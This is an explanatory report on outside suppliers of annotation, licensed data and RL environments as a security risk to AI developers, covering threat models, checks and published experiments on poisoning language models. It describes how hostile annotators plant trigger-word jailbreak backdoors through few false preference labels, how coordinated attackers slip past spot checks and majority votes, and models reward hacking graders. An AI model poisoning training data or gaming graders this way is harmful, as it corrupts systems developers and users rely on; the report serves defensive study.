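# Suppliers of labeled data, licensed data and training environments as a security risk to AI developers

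## What AI developers buy from outside suppliers

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, gets its abilities from training, in which an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model produces the sort of output its makers want. AI developers, the companies that train such models, gather much of the training material themselves, largely from the public web, and buy much of the rest. Outside firms sell them human judgments of model answers, problems written by experts, business records, and software in which a model can practice a job. These suppliers see things that developers otherwise keep secret, such as how an unreleased model behaves and which skills its developer plans to improve next. The material they deliver also shapes the model's weights. A supplier can therefore do harm, carelessly or deliberately, by leaking confidential material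 or supplying bad training material.

Developers disclose little about whom they buy from. Anthropic says the training data for its Claude 4 models includes non-public data from third parties and data from labeling services and paid contractors. When asked which firms supplied most of it, Anthropic answered that the details are proprietary, according to the *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Public knowledge of the trade comes mostly from suppliers' announcements, financial documents that reach the press, and interviews.

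### Answers, preferences and rubrics

Annotation is the work of labeling, writing, ranking or checking training data. Annotators are paid to do this work, usually as contractors. In the simplest case, called supervised fine-tuning, an annotator writes a good answer to a prompt, and the developer trains the model to make each word of that answer more probable.

Writing answers is slow, and people often find it easier to recognize a good answer than to write one. So developers also buy preference data, in which a person has judged which of two or more model answers is better. Meta used more than 10 million human annotations to train its Llama 3 models, according to The Star's *AI data startup Turing triples revenue to $300 million* (2025), and the supplier Turing said one complex annotation can cost up to hundreds of dollars.

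Human preferences affect the language model indirectly, through a separate reward model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. If two answers have scores r(A) and r(B), the usual method treats 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) as the probability that a person prefers A. Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead gives A about 88%. If the annotator chose B, training changes the reward model's weights so that B's score rises relative to A's. After training on many such pairs, the reward model can score answers that nobody has read. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. A few people's choices, and any consistent bias in them,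 can therefore affect answers to many prompts those people never saw.

For specialist work, a choice between two answers gives too little information about what made the better one good. A rubric, which is a written list of scoring criteria, provides that detail. A lawyer's rubric for a memo on a lease might give points for finding the break clause and deduct points for inventing a case. A person or another language model can apply the rubric. Experts also write problems with answers that a program can check. Scoring these problems requires no judgment, but the developer has to place a good deal of trust in whoever wrote the answer key.

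### Licensed data, environments and tests

Some suppliers sell or rent out existing data for training. A collection of such data is called a licensed dataset. *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate* (Dina, 2026) describes a young French company that sells real company records to AI developers. The developers use the records to train agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. OOAK had raised only $3.7 million in seed money before its annual sales rate passed $100 million.

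AI developers also buy reinforcement learning (RL) environments to train agents. An RL environment is software in which a model acts and receives a score. According to Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the trade for the research group Epoch AI around the start of 2026, the environment determines what the model can do (run code, click buttons, search files) and what happens as a result. A task adds an instruction and a grader, which is a test, program or model that scores the attempt. In a copy of Excel, for instance, the task might be to build a table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare the result with a reference solution. One spreadsheet environment can hold hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often holds a single bug to fix.

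The security company Bugcrowd sells training environments made from open-source software with real flaws, and says it has hundreds of thousands of them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches reinforcement learning environments to train AI on real software vulnerabilities* (2026). The model has to find a bug, trigger it, judge whether an attacker could exploit it, and write a fix, and it receives a score at every step.

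Training adjusts a model's weights according to how each attempt's score compares with the average for the same task. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task and two pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. An algorithm such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization) scales these differences and uses them to make the steps in the successful attempts more probable and the steps in the failed ones less probable. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing. Buyers therefore want tasks that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees asked for a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested discarding a task once the model passes about 70% of the time.

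Training strengthens whatever behavior the grader scores highly, even if it is a shortcut, because the algorithm has no access to what the task's author meant.

Developers can also use the same software as an outside test, to score a model rather than train it. An employee of one environment startup told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. A single firm often sells both. Mercor, a supplier that recruits professionals to train and test models, uses the same expert network and evaluation methods across its business, according to its chief executive (Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). When a developer buys both training material and tests from one firm, the tests are a less independent check than they may appear.

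### From developer to annotator

Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at reviewing commercial leases. It sends a supplier a specification, a batch of prompts, and answers from the model in training, or perhaps a live connection to the model. Anyone who reads this material learns what the developer is working on and where its model is weak. The supplier uses the specification to write instructions and set a rate of pay, then looks for people to do the work. Mercor says it has more than five million experts in its network, and Turing says it has more than four million.

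The supplier may pass part of the job to a subcontractor, which receives the instructions, a share of the items and a deadline. The annotator gets a login, some guidelines and one item at a time, often without being told who the customer is. The finished labels go back to the supplier, which checks a portion, merges the batches and delivers a file that may identify each annotator only by a number, so the developer knows little about who made the labels.

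In 2025, Rest of World, a news outlet that covers technology outside the West, found that Chinese AI companies were recruiting Kenyans, many of them students, through WhatsApp to label large volumes of video, according to the summary in The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya*. Shifts ran up to 12 hours and paid as little as 700 shillings, about $5.42. The workers had no contracts, which left them poorly protected and also left a gap in the record. If a batch of labels turned out to be wrong or a video leaked, an investigator would presumably have only a phone number and a mobile payment to go on.

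We can't generalize from this chain to all others, because video labeling is low-priced work and the customers were all Chinese. But long chains also run to American companies. The African Content Moderators Union and the Swiss nonprofit Personaldata.io mapped the flow of work from 39 African countries to subcontractors, most of them in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, and on to clients including Meta and OpenAI (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya new report alleges that big tech companies tend to be secretive*). Their map combines annotation with content moderation and customer service, so it does not show how much training data moves along these routes.

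### What environments cost, and what worries the buyers

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at training-environment startups, leading developers and newer AI labs, nine in calls and nine in writing. Tasks typically cost $200 to $2,000 each. One founder had heard of a task priced at $20,000 but said this was rare. A copy of a simple website cost about $20,000, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, which the study cites. One interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack. Contracts were often worth six or seven figures a quarter.

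A buyer can pay for sole use of a training environment or share it with other customers. Two founders independently said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much. A faulty grader in a shared environment can be used to train several competing models.

The environment company Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, so a bad $200 task can waste twelve times its price. Large purchases are also hard to check. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At the going rate of $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion spent entirely on tasks would buy between 500,000 and five million of them, too many for any staff to read line by line.

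Some developers prefer to build in-house rather than buy. One founder had recently seen "substantially more in-housing". Interviewees said developers do this to avoid the supplier's margin, to use expertise they already have (in AI research, for example), and to keep their training priorities confidential. The last reason matters most for security because it means some buyers already treat an order to a supplier as a disclosure of those priorities.

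The interviewees' main worry about quality was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score from the grader without doing the intended task. A model asked to fix a bug may search for the published solution, or look ahead in the project's history to the change that fixed it. One founder said "many many iterations" go into checking an environment for such loopholes. The people who write the tasks need checking too. A researcher at one of the newer labs wondered how to make sure contractors were "not just using LLMs" to do the work.

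The study draws on 18 people, and its task price is fairly reliable because sellers and at least one researcher on the buying side gave the same range. The exclusivity premium comes from only two founders, and the price of a Slack copy comes from a single remark. Founders also have an interest in describing good environments as scarce and hard to make. Participants broadly agreed that reward hacking is a concern, but nobody in the study measured how often a delivered grader can be fooled. Barber and Denain expected the situation to change considerably within a year, and most of that year has passed.

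### The main suppliers and their customers

Mercor is the best-documented supplier. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of that came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. These numbers come from financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, which names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the top customers. Mercor passes roughly two-thirds of this gross revenue on to contractors, according to a Chinese summary of the same reporting by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor has told investors that model makers will supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, but this is a forecast from a company raising money. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*,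 quotes one of Mercor's investors as saying that the leading labs have been the main buyers so far.

Surge AI, Turing and Handshake have largely the same customers. The research firm Sacra attributes Surge's growth mainly to about 12 leading labs, notably OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta (Sacra's *Surge AI*), and names four of those five as key sources of demand for Turing (Sacra's *Turing*). Eight labs and large cloud companies dominate spending in the market as a whole, according to Sacra's profile of Handshake, *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers*. All these suppliers are private companies, so the sizes below mix press reports with analysts' estimates and do not measure quite the same thing. The figure for Surge, from *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026), is the least reliable.

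| Supplier | Revenue | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | over $2 billion | June 2026, annualized, gross | Riley |
| Scale AI | $1.5 billion | annualized estimate, undated | Sacra |
| Surge AI | $1.4 billion | calendar 2025 | Moreau |
| Handshake | $1.1 billion | yearly rate, 2026 estimate | Sacra |
| Turing | $300 million | 2024 | The Star |

An annualized figure multiplies a recent month or quarter up to a full year, which makes a fast-growing company look bigger. Mercor's annualized $2 billion and its $614 million for six months are both correct.

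Scale AI is moving away from selling to AI developers. Sacra reports that OpenAI and Google cut ties with Scale after Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025, but *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) still lists both among the labs that Scale's frontier data team helps. That team lost dozens of jobs in December 2026 as Scale restructured around business and government work. Scale's customers now include Meta, the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic and the US Department of Defense (Sina Finance, *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官*, 2026).

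With so few buyers, each large supplier is likely to hold confidential work from several rival developers at once, and each large developer has its work spread over several suppliers. Developers also shift their spending between suppliers quickly. Sacra credits part of Handshake's rise to customers who left Scale, and part to Meta's pause in its work with Mercor after a data breach in March 2026. The threat of losing a customer as large as Meta gives a supplier a strong reason to guard what it holds, but these shifts also reward whichever competitor can take on the work immediately. The Information reported in April 2026 that Handshake's annualized revenue from AI training had gone from between $5 million and $10 million to nearly $1 billion in about a year. A company growing at that rate has to find and vet its annotators about as fast.

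## What a supplier could leak, alter or withhold

A supplier of training material could leak secrets or personal data, alter the material, or stop supplying it. These harms match the three categories that computer security usually starts from, which are losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence supply chain vulnerabilities* applies the same categories to bought-in models, datasets and tools, where data can leak, a system's behavior can change, or a service can stop. This kind of threat analysis works out who could do harm, what access they would need and what damage would follow. Because it rests on reasoning, it can show that a harm is possible but not how often it happens.

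### What each harm would look like

A supplier holds a developer's plans and unreleased model answers, as well as personal data such as its annotators' identity documents and the faces in the videos they label. It may also hold test questions and their answers. If these leak, models can train on them, and a high score may then reflect memorization rather than ability. A leak is irreversible, but it does not itself change the developer's model.

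A supplier could poison training data, which means adding examples to change how a model behaves. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from a nonprofit that works on software security, distinguishes sabotage from backdoors. Sabotage makes a model worse on ordinary inputs, so ordinary tests will probably reveal it. A backdoor is behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In OWASP's example, an attacker adds pictures of houses, labeled as fighter planes, to the training data for a missile's camera. A good test set may expose these false labels. But if the attacker mislabels only houses with white crosses on their doors, the test set is unlikely to include one, and the attacker can later paint crosses on real doors to trigger the backdoor.

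A supplier could also tamper with preference data or reinforcement learning (RL) environments. An annotator could pick the worse answer whenever a prompt mentions a certain company, and someone building an RL environment could write a grader that gives full marks to code with a particular weakness.

A developer loses supply when a supplier goes bankrupt, shuts down after an attack or sells itself to a rival. RUSI's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a commentary from a British defense think tank, argues that having few chip suppliers is a danger even if each one is trustworthy. Carmakers faced this danger in November 2025, after the Dutch government moved to take control of the chipmaker Nexperia's European facility and export controls held up the company's chips from China. Human labels are easier to replace than chips because developers already spread their orders across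 suppliers. A pool of rare specialists, or a training environment that only one firm knows how to maintain, would take longer to replace.

Sometimes the customer ends the supply. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, reports a survey of 18 people from 13 organizations in which 28% had changed vendors because of trust or compliance problems.

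### Who could cause it

Five kinds of actor could do these things. The table gives the access each would need and an example of each harm.

| Actor | Access needed | Leak | Alter | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless annotator | An ordinary login | Pastes a confidential prompt into a public chatbot | Guesses, or lets a chatbot answer | Misses deadlines |
| Malicious annotator | An ordinary login, or several | Photographs items and sells them | Lies whenever a chosen phrase appears | Little, unless the skill is rare |
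| Outside intruder | A stolen password or a flaw in the supplier's software | Copies whole projects | Edits labels or graders after the supplier has checked them | Encrypts files and demands a ransom |
| The supplier itself | Nothing beyond the contract | Reuses one customer's rubrics for another | Sells model-written answers as human work | Closes, or drops the customer |
| A state | Any of these routes, or legal power over the firm | Orders the firm to hand over files | Places its own people among the annotators | Imposes sanctions or export bans |

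A careless annotator and a malicious one log in the same way and see the same items, so a limit on what annotators can copy protects against both. Their errors affect training differently, however. Suppose 2% of the comparisons in a batch are wrong. Random errors mostly make the reward model's scores noisier. But if the errors are all on prompts about one company and favor the answer that praises it, the reward model learns to reward praise of that company. Careless errors aren't always random, because annotators who hand their work to the same chatbot will tend to make the same mistakes.

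Annotators usually see one item at a time, but an intruder in the supplier's systems may reach everything at once, including work done for several competing developers. An intruder can also change material after the quality checks, when nobody plans to look at it again.

Suppliers of RL environments have unusual access because their software runs on the developer's own machines. OWASP warns that outside components running where a company builds its models could reach the training data and other assets there. A malicious environment might therefore steal material the developer never sent to any supplier.

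A state can hire annotators or break into systems as anyone else can, but it can also compel a supplier to cooperate. Even a supplier with honest staff and good security may have to obey an order from a court or ministry in the country where it operates, and its customers may never learn of the order.

### How published frameworks classify these threats

Security teams often work from published catalogs of attacks, so a threat missing from them is easier to overlook. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of a model's life when the attack occurs.

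Several of the attacker capabilities they describe fit suppliers well. A person who writes both prompts and answers has "training data control". An annotator who ranks answers controls the labels but not the items, the reverse of their "clean-label" attacker, who can insert items but cannot choose the labels. An annotator knows about as much as their "gray-box" attacker, who knows part of the system and may hold data that resembles the training set.

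Vassilev and colleagues also point out that a backdoor attack requires someone to plant the trigger in training and then present it to the finished model. The second step is easy with a public chatbot, because anyone can type the trigger.

RL environments fit the taxonomy less well. The nearest capability is source code control, defined as changing the code of the learning algorithm or of the libraries it uses. A hostile supplier can use an environment's grader to control which behavior the algorithm strengthens without changing any of that code.

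The taxonomy lists "data collection and scoring" among the new dependencies that AI adds to the software supply chain. Its chapter on supply chain attacks covers both poisoned data and tampered models, although the index lists only tampered models under that heading. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately exclude accidental flaws and leave conventional break-ins to other taxonomies. That scope is reasonable for a work on attacks specific to machine learning, but it excludes most of the grid above and leaves only deliberate alteration. For example, it excludes a tired annotator's wrong label because that is an accident, a rubric stolen from a supplier's server because that is ordinary theft, and a bankruptcy because that is not an attack.

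MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalog of attackers' techniques that the American nonprofit still updates, is more explicit about labeling. Its July 2026 version divides attacks on the AI supply chain into those on hardware, AI software, data, models, container registries and agent tools. The entry on data notes that private datasets often require outside labeling services and that an adversary can poison a dataset by changing the labels from such a service. It does not specify whether the adversary is an intruder, an annotator or the service itself. MITRE rates the entry "Realized", but the entry also covers public datasets and ordinary malware, so the rating does not show that anyone has poisoned a labeling service's output.

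None of MITRE's six categories is about RL environments. Developers often run environments as containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. MITRE's entry on container registries describes an attacker who overwrites a trusted container with a manipulated one. An environment supplier would not need to overwrite anything, because the developer has ordered the container and expects it.

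In OWASP's 2025 Top 10 list, *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* recommends regular audits of suppliers' security, and *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* recommends rigorous vetting of data vendors. Neither mentions annotators or RL environments, and the attacks they describe come mostly through downloaded models, add-ons and software packages, or through documents and public datasets. The list is for people who build applications on top of language models, which largely explains these gaps.

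OWASP (2026) replaced that edition in August. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), supply chain risks fell from third place to fourth and poisoning from fourth to fifth. The ranking gave three-quarters of its weight to a vote among practitioners and the rest to 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases. These databases mostly record flaws in software products and would be unlikely to include a batch of slanted preference labels, so the new ranking is poor evidence about the danger from data suppliers.

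OWASP's separate guide, the one with the missile example, comes closest to covering the whole trade. It lists RLHF datasets and reward functions among the things to protect, mentions labeling pipelines, and includes tampering with data while it is still at the supplier. It recommends comparing the files in use with approved versions, which would reveal an intruder's edits to a grader after the developer approved it, but not faults the grader already had. Like the NIST taxonomy, the guide treats accidental falsehoods in training data as outside security, although a developer who finds a wrong label usually can't tell whether the error was deliberate or careless.

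Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre include labeling and annotation in their map of the AI supply chain. In their survey, 78% of respondents, or about 14 people, said their organization had only limited or partial visibility of its own chain. The sample was small and drawn from fields such as finance, transport and defense, so the result is weak evidence of how well the leading AI developers know their own chains.

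### What a spot check can catch

A developer can guard against bad deliveries by checking a sample. Suppose a supplier delivers 1,000,000 items, 250 of them bad, and the developer checks 10,000 at random. (Some poisoning experiments have needed only about 250 documents.) Each bad item has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 250 are left out is 0.99^250, or about 8%. The sample will contain at least one bad item about 92% of the time.

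Reviewers can also miss bad items that they check. If a reviewer checks 1% of the items and recognizes a bad one only one time in ten, each bad item has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being both sampled and recognized. The chance of catching at least one of 250 bad items is then 1 − 0.999^250, or about 22%. To raise that to 95%, the developer would have to check roughly 119,000 items, nearly twelve times as many.

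The calculation also assumes that the reviewer has an independent 10% chance of recognizing each bad item. An organized attacker would make the items alike, so that a reviewer would recognize either all of them or none. If the chance of recognizing them is 10%, and the sample has a 92% chance of containing at least one, the chance of detection falls to about 9%. Checking the entire delivery would raise it only to 10%. A larger sample helps catch errors that a reviewer can recognize, but it does little against a backdoor whose examples look like ordinary work.

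The check is useful mainly because finding a bad item gives the developer a reason to stop and investigate the whole batch. The sample will contain 2.5 bad items on average, and a developer who deletes those and accepts the rest still trains on more than 247 bad items.

Everything above depends on a random sample. If the supplier chooses the items for review, or an attacker can tell which ones the reviewer will see, either can keep the bad items out of the review. A malicious annotator can also correctly answer all the gold questions (items with known answers mixed into the work to test annotators) by working honestly until the trigger appears.

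### What a majority vote can catch

Suppliers can also give each item to several annotators and keep the majority's answer. Suppose 10% of accounts are hostile, the system assigns three accounts at random to each item, and every honest annotator chooses correctly. Hostile accounts can then decide the answer only when at least two of them are assigned to the same item. The probability of two hostile accounts and one honest one is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7%, and the probability of three hostile ones is 0.1³, or 0.1%, so hostile accounts decide the answer for 2.8% of items. With five annotators per item, the share drops to about 0.9%, but labeling costs two-thirds more.

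Voting also records which accounts disagree with the majority. If the hostile accounts lied on every item, two honest annotators would outvote a lone liar on 24.3% of items, nearly nine failures for each success. A supplier that tracks disagreement would soon notice accounts that are outvoted so often.

Patient attackers would lie only on the items they care about. If the trigger phrase appeared in 1% of a million items, the hostile accounts would hold the majority on about 280 of those 10,000, slightly more than the number of bad items in the spot-check example. Lying would put each hostile account in the minority on less than one extra item in a hundred, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement. The attackers wouldn't need to communicate while they worked, because they could agree on a rule in advance, such as always preferring the answer that names a certain product.

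The assumption that items are assigned to accounts at random is the easiest to break. Suppose a supplier has 1,000 accounts, 100 of them hostile, and only 100 accounts have passed the test to judge medical questions in Swahili. If 50 of those are hostile, they judge half of the Swahili medical items. Specialist work is especially exposed because its pools of accounts are small.

Votes from different accounts may also not be independent, because one person may operate several accounts and annotators in the same chat group may share answers. The supplier counts accounts, so it may record a single opinion as three votes.

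The assumption that honest annotators agree on the right answer holds better for questions with a clear answer than for choices between two decent ones. When the choice is close, attackers can influence the result without holding a majority. For example, if three annotators vote and each honest one is equally likely to choose either answer, a single hostile vote raises the chance of the attacker's preferred answer from 50% to 75%, because that answer then needs only one of the other two votes.

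Voting protects only against bad labels from annotators. An intruder or a dishonest supplier can change the labels after the vote, so the developer has to check its own sample from the file it received.

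## Experiments on poisoned labels and training examples

Since 2023, several groups of researchers have measured how much bad data it takes to change a language model. They act as the malicious annotator by altering part of a dataset, training a model on it, and comparing the result with a model trained on clean data. Because they plant the bad data, they know what caused any change, but their experiments can't show whether anyone has done this through a real supplier. Most of the experiments also leave out the obstacles an attacker would meet at a supplier, such as gold questions and second opinions.

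### Attacks through preference labels

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered an annotator who adds a secret word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. The annotator wants to produce a chatbot that refuses harmful requests unless they include the word. Rando and Tramèr simulated this attack on about 42,500 comparisons that Anthropic had published, using versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

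The researchers first trained reward models on the altered data. A sound reward model scores the safer answer higher. The table shows the share of about 2,200 test comparisons in which the smaller model did so.

| Labels poisoned | Accuracy without the secret word | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
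| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

With 212 false labels, or 0.5% of the data, the reward model preferred the harmful answer more often than not when the word appeared. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall, so a developer running the usual tests would not have noticed the problem. The larger model did no better. Its accuracy when the word appeared fell from 76.3% to 45.1% with the same share of false labels.

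The chatbots trained with these reward models were much harder to corrupt than the reward models themselves. Rando and Tramèr compared answers to 224 test prompts with and without the secret word, and the backdoor did not work until 5% of the labels were false. That is about 2,100 labels, ten times as many as it took to corrupt the reward model. The word had no effect on chatbots trained on clean data. A narrower attack, limited to prompts about murder, worked with 3% of the labels false but did not generalize well to other kinds of harm.

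The setup favored the attacker because the same annotator wrote each prompt and judged its answers, and nobody checked the labels. The 5% estimate may therefore be too low for a supplier that uses majority votes.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, tried to make a model give longer answers, which are less conspicuous than harmful ones. Longer answers cost customers more because AI companies usually charge by the token (a word or piece of a word). They reversed 5% of the labels in a public dataset of about 330,000 comparisons and used it to train LLaMA-7B, an earlier Meta model. The poisoned model's answer was longer than the clean model's for 73.1% of prompts, and the average length rose from 63 tokens to 86.

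As a second comparison, they reversed the same number of labels at random among the pairs in which the longer answer had lost. The resulting model gave longer answers for only 57.1% of prompts, and an automated checker rated 13.7% of its answers harmful, compared with 9.9% for the carefully chosen labels and 7.4% for the clean model. Choosing the labels carefully therefore made the attack stronger and harder to notice. But it required seeing the whole dataset, which a supplier or an intruder may be able to do but an ordinary annotator can't.

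Wang and colleagues also tried dropping the 5% of training examples that the reward model fitted worst as a simple defense, on the theory that false labels would stand out. The share of longer answers fell only to 65.3%, and the share of harmful answers rose to 12.0%. The filter was poorly suited to this attack because the labels had been deliberately chosen so that reversing them made little difference to the fit.

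An attacker can also add new comparisons instead of changing old ones. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) did this to make an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's FLAN-T5 language model mention a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, favorably or unfavorably. They tested 24 combinations of six subjects, two tones and two datasets. They added 2,000 comparisons to a dataset of 44,000 and 3,500 to one of 349,000, and also put some of the planted answers among the fine-tuning examples.

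On the smaller dataset, a clean reward model scored the planted answer above the original best answer 22% of the time, and a poisoned one did so 88% of the time. On the larger dataset, the clean model already did so 65% of the time, so the increase to 90% with poisoning is less impressive.

Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if mentions in the desired tone kept increasing over three rounds of training and reached at least 10% of the top-ranked answers, and 18 of the 24 attacks met that standard. Favorable mentions were easier to produce. On the smaller dataset, each of the six subjects was mentioned favorably in at least 95% of answers. That would be hard for a developer to miss, so a real attacker would want a weaker effect or one that appears only in response to a trigger.

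### From the reward model to the final model

A poisoned reward model does not necessarily produce a poisoned chatbot, mainly because the corrupted scores cannot reinforce the kind of answer an attacker wants if the language model never writes it.

Baumgärtner and colleagues' results suggest roughly how often the language model must write such answers for the attack to work. For each prompt, they drew 32 answers from the model and trained it further on the one the reward model scored highest. The attack succeeded in every case where more than 5.3% of the model's answers already mentioned the subject in the desired tone before this training. If that rate is the same for every prompt, at least one of the 32 answers will contain such a mention for 1 − 0.947^32, or about 82%, of prompts. At a rate of 0.1%, the figure is about 3%, so the reward model can rarely select the planted kind of answer.

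A rare trigger makes the attack even harder. If the secret word appears in only 0.5% of the prompts used for reinforcement learning, the model has few chances to learn the behavior the attacker wants, and it may still refuse most of those prompts. The usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model also discourages a large change in behavior.

This gap between the two models suggests a defense. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to rank the poisoned language model's answers, it picked few of the planted ones until they made up the majority. They therefore recommend getting reward-model data and fine-tuning data from different sources. However, they only re-ranked finished answers and did not retrain the language model with the clean scores. Separate sourcing would also fail if both suppliers passed the work to the same subcontractor. They considered the other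 common defense, searching the data for poisoned items, unpromising because the planted answers closely resembled the originals.

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Even then, a model can learn a false preference that has little effect on what it writes. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an experiment in which 10% of the comparisons were false. The models learned to assign the attacker's answers a higher probability than the alternatives, but this carried over only partly to the answers they wrote for new prompts. This is probably because DPO works on relative probability. An answer with a one-in-a-million chance is more probable than one with a one-in-a-billion chance, but the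 model will almost never write either.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), the broadest survey of such attacks, covers 22 models and eight scenarios. It found that the effect grew with the share of poisoned preference data and that larger models were not reliably more resistant. Triggers that never appeared in the poisoned data could also set off the planted behavior, so a backdoor may respond to more triggers than the attacker intended.

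### Counts and percentages

Those experiments measure the poison mainly as a percentage of the dataset. Whether an attack needs a fixed percentage or a fixed number of examples matters a great deal when a supplier provides only a small part of the data. Suppose a supplier delivers 5,000 of a developer's 1,000,000 training examples. An attack that needs 5% of the dataset takes 50,000 bad examples, ten times the supplier's whole delivery. If the attack needs 250 examples regardless of the dataset's size, the supplier's data has to be only 5% poisoned, and buying more data elsewhere doesn't protect the developer.

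Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned samples mattered in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text gathered mostly from the web. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), they trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The poisoned samples were meant to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. Perplexity is higher the less predictable a text is.

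At every model size, 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200, but 100 were not enough for the attack to work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, a more than twentyfold difference that hardly changed the result.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, which uses data closer to what suppliers sell. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The model still refused when the trigger was missing or slightly different. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

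These backdoors might not survive the later training stages that turn a model into a chatbot, which Souly and colleagues did not test. In a related experiment, a trigger made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues also mention that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who write fine-tuning data, but say researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of tampering with the web.

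There are good reasons to doubt that a fixed number of false labels would be enough with preference data. A poisoned document contains the text that the model learns to produce, whereas a false label only marks one of two answers as better, and honest labels may counteract it. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyzes how false and honest labels compete in a simplified version of DPO, where a model's preferences depend on a weighted sum of fixed features of each answer. Reversing one label then shifts the total pull on the weights (the gradient) by a fixed amount of at most 2β, where β is a training setting. If the honest data pulls away from the attacker's goal with strength G, the attacker must reverse at least G / (2β) labels.

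With β = 0.1 and G = 100, for example, the minimum is 500 labels. Doubling the dataset with similar honest comparisons would roughly double both G and the minimum. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis by Nika and colleagues (2025), in which the number of poisoned pairs an attacker must add grows in proportion to the dataset's size.

These results may be consistent with the fixed number that Souly and colleagues found. Honest annotators express many preferences about politeness or safety, so G is large for an attacker who wants to change those behaviors everywhere, but they express none about how a model should respond to a secret word they have never seen. A fixed number of examples might therefore be enough for a backdoor with a rare trigger, while a change in general behavior would require a percentage of the dataset. This is a conjecture, and the experiments on preference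 data don't settle it. Rando and Tramèr's reward model broke at 212 false labels, close to Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, but they used a single dataset size, so nobody knows whether 212 would be enough in a dataset ten times as large.

Their evidence suggests that the strength of the backdoor in the final chatbot may depend more on the percentage of false labels than on the number. Two passes over data with 3% false labels exposed the model to false labels more times than one pass at 5%, yet produced a weaker backdoor. But repeating old examples isn't the same as adding new ones. A better test would hold the number of false labels fixed, vary the number of unpoisoned ones, and run the whole of RLHF each time, but none of these studies did that.

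The analysis of label reversals has led to a defense. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, calculate which comparisons would do the most damage if reversed, and remove them or give them less weight. The damage depends on how much the two answers differ, regardless of which was preferred, so a developer can calculate it without knowing which labels are false. If an attacker can reverse at most K labels and the developer removes the K most influential comparisons, only reversals among the remaining, less influential comparisons can affect training.

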